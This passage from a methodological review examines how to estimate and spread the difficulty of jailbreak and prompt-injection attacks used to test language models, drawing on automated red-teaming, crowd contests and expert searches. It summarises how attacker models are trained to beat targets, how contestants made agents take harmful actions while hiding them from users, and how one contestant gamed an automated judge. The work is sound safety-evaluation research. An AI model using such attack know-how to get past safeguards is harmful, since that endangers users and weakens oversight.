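Estimating the difficulty of an attack that beats all 50 models requires adding models that are more robust, not just more of the same kind. An attack with b = 4 has about a 70% chance of beating all 50. Adding another 50 models from the same distribution only lowers the chance that it beats every model to 48%. Adding five models at θ = 4 instead, each of which resists the attack half the time, lowers that chance to about 2%. Similarly, adding five very fragile models can reveal the difficulty of a weak attack that all the others resist.

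Fragile models are much easier to add than robust ones, since evaluators can use old models or ones with little safety training. They can't add models more robust than any that exist, so they may have to keep the attacks that succeed against every model and calibrate them later.

The panel has little effect when it is already wide. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a smaller panel of 134 models for one analysis, only 12 of the 5,067 items lost all their variation.

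A prior can give every attack a finite difficulty estimate, but the estimates for the strongest and weakest attacks depend heavily on the prior chosen. Spagliardi and colleagues used their software's default prior for difficulty, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior pulls those extreme estimates towards the middle, so a test set may appear to cover a narrower range of difficulty than it does.

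### How the panel and later training change difficulty

Because the panel sets the scale, the same attack can have different difficulties in different calibrations. Suppose an attack has b = 1.5 and a = 1.5 on a panel with an average robustness of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On the same scale, a newer panel has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If evaluators calibrate the attack on the new panel alone, they get b = 0 and a = 0.75, although neither the attack nor any model has changed. They can convert between the two scales if enough models or attacks appear in both calibrations.

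Drift is harder to correct. Developers train models on known attacks, and a model may learn to resist those without getting better at resisting new ones. The known attacks then become easier to resist relative to the others, and changing the scale's zero or unit can't fix this. Evaluators who keep using the old difficulties will give newer models too much credit for resisting familiar attacks, and so will overestimate their robustness.

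Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not measure this kind of drift, but they caution that items may not stay informative for future models. Evaluators could look for drift by calibrating the same attacks on older and newer models, putting both calibrations on one scale, and checking which attacks had become easier than the rest.

The panel's models can also change without notice. One hosted model in the study gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items after two months. Resampling accounted for a difference of only 2.0%, so the researchers conclude that the model's behaviour had changed. The case is less clear than that comparison suggests, because the median model gave inconsistent results on 25% of items in that benchmark.

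### How many models are enough?

In a leave-one-out analysis, Sun and colleagues repeated the calibration with each of their 12 models removed in turn, and concluded that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates. This is encouraging, but removing one model is a mild test, and the benchmarks measured capabilities rather than resistance to attacks. Each model also tried each item up to 32 times, compared with once in the 192-model study.

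Repeated attempts reduce the noise in each model's result, but Takayama and Shimizu point out that these attempts do not add independent test-takers. In their simulations with up to 1,000 models, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models.

Their standard errors also assume that the models are independent, but related models may share training data or methods. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 36 of the 192 in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, so the panel probably contains less information than 192 unrelated models would.

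A larger panel of models may not help estimate the difficulty of attacks that barely discriminate. Software often fits a slope a and an intercept d, then calculates difficulty as b = −d/a. If d is −0.2, a small drop in the slope from 0.1 to 0.05 raises b from 2 to 4. Takayama and Shimizu had data from about 6,500 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items still had a fitted slope of zero, which leaves their difficulty undefined.

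They propose getting more information from each model by recording the probability it assigns to the correct answer, rather than only whether it was right. In their simulations, starting from 100 models with right-or-wrong results, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. This result depends on their assumption that the probabilities are less noisy. The method is also hard to apply to most attacks, because models respond in free text rather than choosing from a list. The nearest equivalent for those attacks is the share of repeated attempts that a model resists.

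*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests four estimation tools in 18,000 simulated conditions, with item parameters and ability distributions taken from six language model benchmarks. Classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The tools that did scale could still give unreliable item estimates and rankings with few models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

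Safety calibrations often have both problems. Spagliardi and colleagues had between 29 and 82 models per benchmark, and on the Anthropic Red Team collection most of them were bunched near the top. They also used variational inference, one of the four tools in the simulations. They consider the assumptions of item response theory reasonable for single-prompt benchmarks because the fitted models closely reproduce the benchmark scores. Matching those scores is weaker evidence than accurate estimates for individual attacks would be. With panels of this size, evaluators can probably sort attacks into weak, middling and strong, but they shouldn't rely much on small differences in b.

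### Other scales of difficulty

Calibration only works for attacks that evaluators have already run on a panel of models. Authors can instead rate the difficulty of their own attacks, which takes little effort and works even for attacks that every model resists. But these ratings are guesses about what will be difficult for models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* similarly treats HarmBench's categories, which separate direct requests from those embedded in a longer scenario, as hypotheses to test against the responses.

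Attacker time, meaning how long someone needed to find a working attack, is measured in a familiar unit that does not depend on a panel. However, it measures the effort of the search, which may have little to do with how hard the attack is for other models to resist. An attack that took a week to find may work on only one model, while one found in five minutes may work on most. The time also depends on the attacker's skill, and anyone who copies a published attack needs almost no time.

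A third option is to predict difficulty from an attack's text. Truong and colleagues train a model to do this on items of known difficulty. Evaluators could use such a predictor to screen thousands of candidate attacks and run only those likely to fill a gap in the difficulty range.

However, if the researchers had dropped every attack that had the same outcome on every model, the predictor would have no training examples from beyond either end of the panel's range, and a prediction of b = 5 might be extrapolation. To check that prediction, evaluators would need models robust enough to resist the attack some of the time.

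## Attacks generated or filtered by machine

Evaluators can use language models to write attacks in bulk. These attacks often cluster in difficulty, though, because of how developers train the generator and how evaluators choose which attacks to keep.

### The generation loop

Most automated red teaming repeats four steps. A generator, usually a language model, proposes attacks. A target model responds, a judge scores the responses, and the scores guide the next round of attacks. Developers can show the generator its earlier attacks with their scores, or retrain it to produce more attacks like the ones that worked.

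*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, which gives the generator its scores. The generator, GPT-4, proposes harmful topics and writes requests about each. A single candidate model answers them, and GPT-4 receives that model's refusal rates before proposing more topics. The objective is to find topics with the highest ASR, averaged over a group of models. Li and colleagues report an ASR 20% higher than on existing safety sets such as HarmBench.

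This objective favours strong attacks over a spread of difficulty. A set on which every model fails every request would get the highest score, even though it could not separate the models. Li and colleagues also score how far apart the models' accuracies are for benchmarks in subjects such as history, but not in the safety objective.

If attacks are scored only as successes or failures, one that barely beats the target model gets the same score as one that would beat every existing model. Training then doesn't reward the generator for making attacks much stronger than the target requires. A generator trained against a fragile model may therefore produce few attacks that succeed against a robust one.

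One popular training method, group-relative policy optimisation, makes the learning depend even more on the target. The generator writes a group of attacks with the same goal, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all of them succeed or all fail, the generator learns nothing from the group. With 16 attacks per group, nearly every group contains both successes and failures when each attack has a 50% chance of success, but only 15% of groups do when the chance is 1%. The generator therefore learns mostly from goals it already achieves some of the time, and slowly from those the target is best defended against.

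### Generators that collapse onto a few patterns

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration of machine-generated attacks. It compared several methods, from asking a model for test questions to training it with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning drew out offensive replies most often, but its questions were less varied.

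More recent generators have the same problem. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker model in three separate runs, rewarding it only for success. At regular intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests unseen in training. Tava measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same request, computed from text embeddings. After 24 updates, the three attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity, while their first-attempt success rates rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. Diversity did not decline steadily, and in two runs it rose well above its starting level before falling.

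A follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared three training setups to find the cause of the narrowing. In two of them, the target also learned to refuse the attacks that had beaten it. Diversity in the table is relative to the untrained attacker, which scores 1. The last column gives the share of attacks that beat the original target. Before training, this share was 4%.

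| Training setup | Diversity after 12 updates | Diversity after 24 updates | Success after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target learns too | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Target stays fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Target learns too, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

The diversity of the attacks fell in all three setups. It fell sooner against a fixed target, which might suggest that developers should keep updating the target, but this result is less certain because each setup was run only once. The first two setups were identical until after the second update, and by then their diversity scores already differed by 0.16, so some of the later gap could be chance.

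Tava thinks the reward is probably the main cause. In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were closer together in meaning than the full set of attacks. Rewarding success alone would pull the attacker towards that cluster, although Tava did not test this by changing the reward.

One attack pattern may come to dominate even if its advantage is small. Late in the run where the target also learned, 83% to 88% of the training attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest, so the attacker had largely stopped using alternatives that worked nearly as well.

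These experiments measured variety, and Tava did not estimate how difficult each attack was. Attacks with the same opening could still range from weak to strong. But their difficulties are likely to change together, because a developer who trains a model to recognise the opening could make most of the set easy to resist at once.

#### Rewarding variety

The obvious remedy is to reward attackers for variety as well as success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tried this by adding a diversity term to the training of its attacker, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The attacker's success rate fell slightly on the kinds of request it had trained on but rose on others. Its successful attacks were also more varied than those of the untrained model.

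Adding the diversity term made training collapse under the settings that had worked best without it. The attacker almost never succeeded, even on familiar kinds of request, and the researchers could not explain the collapse.

Another approach is to require the search to produce varied attacks. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) required their set of attacks to meet a minimum level of diversity and to expose failures across six threat categories. With the same number of queries, their system found 47 validated failures in one open-weight model, while expert testers found 12. They credit the diversity requirement with keeping the search from collapsing onto a few templates. However, the count doesn't measure how many of the attacks would succeed against a more robust model.

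Like broad topic coverage, variety doesn't guarantee a range of difficulty. It makes it more likely that some attacks will fill a gap in the range, but evaluators still have to calibrate the attacks to find out whether any do.

### How capable the generator is

The strength of machine-written attacks also depends on the generator's capability relative to the target's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so they would write attacks, and used four automated methods against 29 targets. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each pair, the researchers used the attack success rate of the most successful method.

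The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, with a correlation above 0.84 between an attacker's score and its average attack success rate (ASR). Attacks on more capable targets generally succeeded less often.

To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues converted each model's score p to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and defined the capability gap δ as the attacker's logit minus the target's. For most targets, ASR followed an S-shaped curve in δ. The median curve was approximately:

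ASR = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.73δ − 0.79)))

For an attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, about the level of the strongest in the study, the median curve predicts an ASR of 68% against a target that scores 40%. The predicted ASR falls to 31% against a target that scores 62% and to 9% against one that scores 80%.

This curve has the same form as the two-parameter model, with the target's capability in place of its robustness. The discrimination is 1.73, and the difficulty is the attacker's capability minus 0.46. An attacker that scores 62% would therefore achieve half its goals against a target that scores about 51%. The comparison is loose because an "item" here is a whole campaign of up to 25 attempts at one goal, tailored to the target. Still, it suggests that a single generator tends to produce attacks of similar difficulty, and that using generators of different capabilities could widen the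 range.

Strong attacks are harder to generate. Attack success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker, and never exceeded 20% at the largest capability gaps (δ below −3.5). An evaluator whose generator is much weaker than the newest models may get many weak and moderate attacks but very few that could distinguish between those models.

However, general capability predicts robustness imperfectly. Four of Meta's early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Capability may also be a poor predictor of how well specially trained attackers perform, though Panfilov and colleagues note that these often do badly against newer targets. The study also included no target newer than the first half of 2025. The curve depends on the gap rather than on absolute capability, so it might still hold for later models,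 but that needs testing.

The judge inside the loop matters less than the attacker, at least when evaluators keep every attempt. When Panfilov and colleagues varied the judge for two fixed attackers, the ASR over all 25 attempts hardly changed. More capable judges did raise the ASR when only the top-ranked attack counted, because they were better at picking the best attempt. A test set that keeps one attack per goal could therefore end up too easy because the judge ranked a weaker attempt above a stronger one.

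### Are machine-written attacks a good substitute?

The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter lists three threats to tests written by language models, one of which is that the items may have a narrow range of difficulty because models tend to write typical examples and neglect unusual ones. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when their generator kept proposing well-known topics, which made the questions too easy. They addressed this by feeding past accuracies back to the generator.

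Asking the generator for harder attacks may not work, since language models are poor judges of difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had models predict how hard students would find the questions in a large reading and writing test. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578 for agreement with the real difficulty levels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All the models struggled to identify hard questions, and the more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. These were exam questions, so the result may not carry over to attacks, but evaluators shouldn't assume that the attacks a generator labels "easy" and "hard" differ in difficulty.

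Repetition also makes a set look more precise than it is, because the test information formula assumes independent results and near-copies don't provide them. Suppose 1,000 attacks come from 20 templates, with 50 attacks each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5 even among equally robust models. The standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of about 39 independent attacks. An evaluator who treated all 1,000 as independent would report a standard error about five times too small.

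The remaining threat is that the generator and the models under test may share a lineage. The Stanford chapter argues that a model writing its own test may miss its own weaknesses because it cannot detect them. In red teaming, the bias could also go the other way, if a model is especially good at finding wording that works on closely related models. In either case, the attacks would be easier or harder for the generator's family than for other equally robust models. The relationship can be as close as in the Qwen3-8B experiment, where the same model served as the target, the judge and the starting point for the attacker.

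#### Comparing difficulties with human-written items

The Stanford chapter proposes a check on synthetic items. Evaluators take pairs of items that target the same content, one written by a model and one by a person, and calibrate both. The difficulties should match up to a constant:

b(synthetic) ≈ b(human) + c

If c is −0.5, the synthetic items are all half a unit easier, and evaluators can correct for that. The chapter suggests checking 20 to 50 human-written items and, as a rule of thumb, accepting the synthetic items if the correlation (r) between the two sets of difficulties is above 0.8.

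A high correlation doesn't show that the difficulties differ only by a constant. Suppose the human-written attacks range from b = −2 to b = 2, and each synthetic attack has half the difficulty of its partner. The correlation is 1, but the synthetic set stops at b = 1 and has no attacks hard enough to test the most robust models. To detect this, evaluators should also compare the spread of difficulties in the two sets.

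The threshold is also less exact than it looks. A correlation of 0.8 from 20 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.92, and with 50 pairs the interval is still 0.67 to 0.88. Errors in the difficulty estimates also lower the correlation. With a panel of 12 models, the standard error of b is at least 0.46 for attacks with a = 1.5. If true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, the expected correlation is at most about 0.83 even when every synthetic attack matches its partner perfectly, so good items could easily fail the check.

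The chapter demonstrates the check only with simulated items. In the simulation, "good" synthetic items keep the human items' order of difficulty, while items collapsed into a narrow band lose it. This illustrates what the check is meant to catch but doesn't show how often real generators pass.

The nearest measured case is a student exam written by GPT-4o. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) had the model write 22 multiple-choice questions for a course on language processing and gave them to 45 students. They dropped five questions because every student had the same result on them. They report a mean difficulty of −4.31 for the other 17, which would make the exam extremely easy.

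That mean is unreliable. The difficulties listed in the paper average −3.28, and one question, with a discrimination close to zero, has a difficulty of −45.39. Ten of the 17 questions have negative discriminations, which means that students with higher estimated ability were more likely to get them wrong. For these ten, a positive difficulty (b) does not indicate a hard question. The odd values may arise because the researchers estimated ability from both the exam answers and the students' star ratings of the questions, so the estimates may partly reflect how generously students rated them.

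The fitted curves are more informative. They give a student of average ability a 67% to 99% chance of answering each of the 17 questions correctly, with an average of 89%. The exam was therefore easy for this class and had no hard questions. The paper concludes that GPT-4o's questions can match those written by people, but the students took no human-written exam. The study had few students and questions and no attacks, so it only weakly suggests that machine-written attack sets would also be too easy.

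### Keeping only the attacks that work

Evaluators often run attacks on a model and keep only those that succeed, whether people or machines wrote them. This makes the set more difficult, but it also makes its contents depend on the model used for filtering.

The practice has a history in ordinary language tests. HellaSwag (2019), a test of common sense, used adversarial filtering, in which a program selects items that fool current models. According to the Stanford chapter, the resulting items were trivially easy for people but hard for language models. For Adversarial NLI (2020), people wrote items to try to fool a model that judged whether one statement followed from another, and the researchers brought in stronger models over three rounds. Dynabench, an online platform, extended this approach by having people write items that current models get wrong.

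#### A worked example

Suppose evaluators have a large pool of attacks with a = 1.5, whose difficulties are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They run each attack once on a filtering model at θ = 1 and keep the ones that succeed.

The filter keeps about a quarter of the pool. The average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.82, close to the filtering model's own level, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.84. The remaining attacks cluster around that level because the filter removes most of the weak attacks and the pool had few that were much stronger than the filtering model. If the generator had written many extremely strong attacks, the filter would have kept nearly all of them.

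| Share of attacks resisted | Whole pool | Kept attacks, original results | Kept attacks, new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering model (θ = 1) | 75% | 0% | 55% |
| Equally robust model (θ = 1) | 75% | – | 55% |
| Fragile model (θ = −1) | 25% | – | 10% |

The filter keeps only attacks that succeeded against the filtering model, so their ASR against that model is 100%. When evaluators rerun them on the same model, only 45% succeed, because many of the original successes were due to chance. Evaluators can avoid the inflated figure by scoring new responses instead of the ones they used for filtering.

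Filtering also keeps attacks that the model resisted but the judge wrongly marked as successful. When few attacks succeed, many of the "strong" attacks that evaluators select may be errors of this kind.

#### Unfair rankings

A ranking based on the original results would place the filtering model too low. That model would score 0%, while an equally robust model would score 55% and the fragile model, which is two units less robust, would score 10%.

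Collecting new responses solves this problem only if the filtering model's failures vary from run to run. If the model instead fails on certain phrasings every time, and other models fail on different ones, the filter selects attacks that exploit the filtering model's particular weaknesses, and rerunning them will not bring its score up to 55%. Closely related models may share some of these weaknesses and score lower too. Evaluators can avoid the worst of this effect by leaving the filtering model out of the comparison.

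The same goes for sets that people write with a model in the loop, because a writer who revises an attack until it beats one model is filtering by hand. Using a series of models, as in Adversarial NLI, could widen the range of difficulty if the final set includes attacks from both early and later rounds.

#### Comparing models at the same difficulty

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, propose dividing benchmark items into bins by difficulty and comparing models within each bin. A model's overall score is the average of its bin scores, weighted by the share of items in each bin. Adding hard items gives the harder bins more weight, so the overall score can fall even if the model does just as well on items of any given difficulty.

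Suppose a model resists 90% of weak attacks, 60% of middling ones and 10% of strong ones. On a set with 60% weak, 30% middling and 10% strong attacks, it resists 73% overall. If filtering reverses the proportions to 10%, 30% and 60%, it resists only 33%. An evaluator who knows the model's score at each strength and the original proportions can still calculate the 73%.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues developed the method with image classifiers. In their main example, overall accuracy fell from 77% on the original images to 69% on a harder set, even though training on hard images had made the classifier better at them. Plotting accuracy against difficulty separates the effect of the harder test images from the effect of training. It also shows that some classifiers trained on the harder sets got worse at easy images, which can't be seen from overall accuracy alone.

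The method works only if the hard items in each bin are typical of items at that difficulty. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues met this condition by basing difficulty on the average errors of many models and taking the hardest images from the original collection. Attacks that survive a filter based on one model don't meet it, because they over-represent that model's weaknesses at every level of difficulty. In the worked example, the filtering model's original results would be 0% in every bin, so no reweighting could recover its 75% on the whole pool.

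It is therefore safer to choose strong attacks by their difficulty for a varied panel of models than to keep any attacks that beat a single model. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues add that the panel's models should predate the adversarial rounds. Developers may have trained some later models on earlier versions of the benchmark, and the difficulty estimates would then partly reflect that training.

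## Attacks written by crowds, competitors and specialists

The strength of an attack depends on the writer's experience and on working conditions, such as how much time writers have, what they are paid for and whether they can see the model's responses. An expert with half an hour may well write weaker attacks than an amateur with a month, even though evaluators often expect strong attacks from experts and weak ones from crowdworkers.

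### Time, pay and feedback

A time limit excludes the attacks that take longest to find. Suppose a tester has a constant chance per minute of finding a working attack, and finding one takes ten minutes on average against one model and seven hours against another. A 30-minute session will succeed 95% of the time against the first model but only 7% of the time against the second. The resulting test set will have almost no attacks that beat the second model, despite having plenty that beat the first.

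Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Incentives included fixed payments, prize money and appeals to contribute to AI safety.

A fixed payment per attack gives people little reason to improve an attack that is already good enough to submit. Payment per success rewards stronger attacks, but may also steer people towards fragile models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which attackers succeeded about once in 12 attempts against the most fragile model and once in 200 against the most robust. If every success earned the same amount, an attempt on the fragile model would earn about 17 times as much on average. A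 prize for being the first to beat a model has the opposite effect, since the models nobody has beaten yet tend to be the robust ones.

Some prizes reward qualities other than an attack's strength. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Competitors could take the prize from each other by finding a shorter prompt, which encouraged them to keep trimming attacks that already worked. This trimming could make the attacks weaker against other models.

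Feedback lets people revise an attack until it works. In the contest Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants saw each response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and made about four attempts for every submission. This probably helped them find stronger attacks, though revising against one model also fits the attack to that model's weaknesses, as filtering does. Attackers can also carry lessons from one model to the next. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) caution that the ASR for OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model joined their contest late.

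None of these contests varied pay or time limits experimentally, so their effects on difficulty are plausible but unmeasured.

### An experiment on instructions

Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment on instructions, using language models instead of people as the attackers. They took the sets of instructions from five real exercises with human attackers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the red-teaming company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, from a broad category to one specific harm. This produced 45 sets of instructions.

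For each set, a small open-weight model wrote 100 attacks and refined them with an automated method. The researchers ran 22,500 attacks in all on five open-weight models. A second language model judged the 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | ASR |
|---|---|
| Target harm: broad, intermediate or specific | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
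| Examples: with or without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with or without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

All 45 sets were tested on the same five models, so a higher ASR roughly means that the attacks were harder to resist on average. The largest gap, between instructions with and without examples, corresponds to about a third of a unit of difficulty if a = 1.5. This is noticeable but small compared with the four units between the weakest and strongest attacks in the mixed set described earlier. The averages also don't show whether any of the instructions produced a wider spread of difficulty.

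The kind of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as the target model did (1.31). More detailed instructions to attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in some cases and lowered it in others. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the ASR for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to 5.3% with the most specific ones, which named a severe harm that the model was well defended against. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest ASR across the five models, at 22.7%. Instructions therefore affect difficulty partly by changing what attackers ask for, as well as how skilfully they ask.

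The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the sample size suggests. The researchers set the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the five original documents, which differ in many other ways. With only five documents, one document with unusual instructions could produce much of the gap, however many attacks the researchers ran.

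It is also unclear how far the findings apply to people. Unlike a language model, a person may get bored partway through long instructions or do only enough work to get paid. Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much more capable attacker model and found the same main patterns, with higher ASRs throughout. This makes the patterns more credible for machine attackers, but the researchers say that simulations cannot replace studies with human participants.

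### Paid crowds

The best-known crowd-written set is the Anthropic Red Team collection, which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). It contains 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers, whom Anthropic recruited through the online platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Anthropic gave them open-ended instructions to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested some topics. Each worker held a short conversation with a model. At every turn the model generated two responses, and the worker continued from the more harmful one.

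Afterwards, the workers rated the success of their own attacks on a five-point scale, and they could have different ideas of what counted as bad behaviour. Other reviewers later rated some of the same conversations and often disagreed about how successful the attacks had been.

The study covered models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters under four safety conditions, ranging from no safety measure to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between responses. Larger models trained this way were harder to attack, while the other kinds of model showed no clear trend with size. The most resistant models generated several candidate responses and chose the least harmful. They often avoided harm by being evasive, so part of their apparent robustness may have been over-refusal.

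About 50 of the hundreds of workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much more successful than others. The collection's difficulty therefore depends heavily on the habits of a small group.

The original ratings are a poor measure of attack difficulty. Each conversation involved only one model, so a high rating could mean the attack was strong or the model was fragile. Modern models resist nearly all of these attacks, but this may be due as much to the models of 2022 as to the workers' skill, since workers had little reason to keep strengthening an attack that already worked against a fragile model.

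### Public competitions

Competitions also draw on the public, but they offer larger rewards and can run for weeks. Zou and colleagues and Dziemian and colleagues each analysed a competition held on Gray Swan's online platform. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools, for example to send emails or edit code. Some attacks were direct messages to the agent, and others were indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

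| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The organisers paid only about $3 and $5 in prizes per successful attack. These figures leave out the unpaid time of everyone who won little or nothing, which was probably worth more than the prizes.

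The attacks may have differed in difficulty despite the similar success rates, because the contests used different models and scenarios and the later one set a stricter rule. In most of its scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final response. Success rates also depend on how researchers count attempts. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions, which gives an overall ASR of 12.7%.

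#### Success across targets

Every model in the earlier contest failed at least once in every scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, so a single contest can produce attacks of very different strength, depending on where the organisers let people attack.

In the later contest, the ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies roughly 60 and 1,670 successes. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds but Opus 4.5 in only 13. The raw collection of successful attacks therefore contains many that beat fragile models and very few that beat the most robust one.

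To build a benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues took at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This cap limited how many attacks could come from the fragile models, but only 44 of the resulting 2,679 had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5.

They then reran the benchmark on all the contest models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model, 44% to 81% of the time depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern and suggested using an attack's success on other models as a proxy for its strength.

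This is good evidence that public contests can produce both weak and strong attacks, but neither study calibrated the attacks by estimating the difficulty of each one. The robustness of the model an attack first beat is only a rough guide to its difficulty, because some first successes are lucky. Many of the attacks failed when the researchers tried them again on the same model.

#### Effort and success across participants

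The average participant made about 900 attempts in the first contest and 585 in the second, but effort was uneven. Dziemian and colleagues report that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Each model had a similar number of attackers, mostly between 130 and 160, and the researchers found no clear link between that number and the model's ASR. This makes it less likely that the robust models only looked robust because few people attacked them.

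The same researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and found five. The largest had 63 attacks, all by one person, and covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Three of the other four groups were also each written by one person. All 63 attacks could become easy to resist at once, as could machine-written attacks that share an opening.

Prize money also encourages people to exploit the judge. In a scenario that prohibited an agent from writing in French, one contestant had it repeat a word that looks almost the same in English. The automated judge accepted this as a violation, although the rule was clearly not meant to cover it. Harmless requests of this kind can pass for strong attacks. Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge to filter the attacks for their benchmark, which should remove some of these cases.

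### Specialists and the time they need

Specialists can adapt an attack over several messages as they learn how a model responds. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents 537 successful conversations by experienced red teamers, containing 2,912 prompts, or about five per conversation. On HarmBench, the red teamers had attack success rates above 70% against defences with reported rates below 10% under automated attacks.

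Those defences were much weaker than the automated results suggested. But the automated attacks were limited to one message, while people could send several, so the format may explain part of the gap. A program that could hold a conversation might have done much better.

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests in a field. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), finding one for biological misuse took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

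#### What hours measure

Hours-to-success measures how long it takes to find an attack, not how hard the finished attack is to resist. That time includes learning how the safeguards work, trying ideas that fail and making a method general enough to reuse. It matters to developers who want to deter attackers, because someone who might give up after an afternoon is unlikely to find an attack that takes a week.

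Search time can rise while difficulty stays the same. If a developer starts suspending accounts that send suspicious requests, attackers may need much longer to find a working prompt, even though the model is no better at resisting attacks.

Unlike "twice as difficult", "twice as long" has a clear meaning. But someone who already has a method that works on similar models will finish sooner than an equally skilled person starting from nothing.

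#### Why a few searches or items are not enough

Search times vary so much that a single search gives a poor estimate of the average. If the chance of success is constant from minute to minute, a search that took seven hours is consistent with an average anywhere from 2 to 277 hours (a 95% interval). Five searches that averaged seven hours would narrow the interval to 3.4 to 22 hours.

AISI's two times differ by a factor of at least 42. If each came from one search, this would only barely rule out that the average search times are equal, under the same assumption. Real search times probably vary less than this assumption implies, because even a lucky expert needs time to learn about the model. The evidence for a real improvement may therefore be stronger than this calculation suggests. Evaluators would learn much more from several independent searches per model.

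They also need to count failed searches. If ten experts each have eight hours and only three succeed, the average time of those three makes the model look much easier to break than it is. The analysis should record the other seven times as "more than eight hours", just as it records an attack that beats a whole panel as having a difficulty above some bound.

Small sets of expert attacks also give imprecise estimates. Ten attacks with a = 1.5, all matched to a model's robustness, give a standard error of 0.42, so the 95% interval extends about 0.8 units either way. Such a set can reliably separate two models only if they differ by more than a unit. If a model resists 22 of 44 attacks, the 95% interval for its true resistance rate is about 36% to 64%. These calculations assume independent attacks, so the real uncertainty is greater when a specialist reuses a favourite method.

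### A small test set with mixed authors

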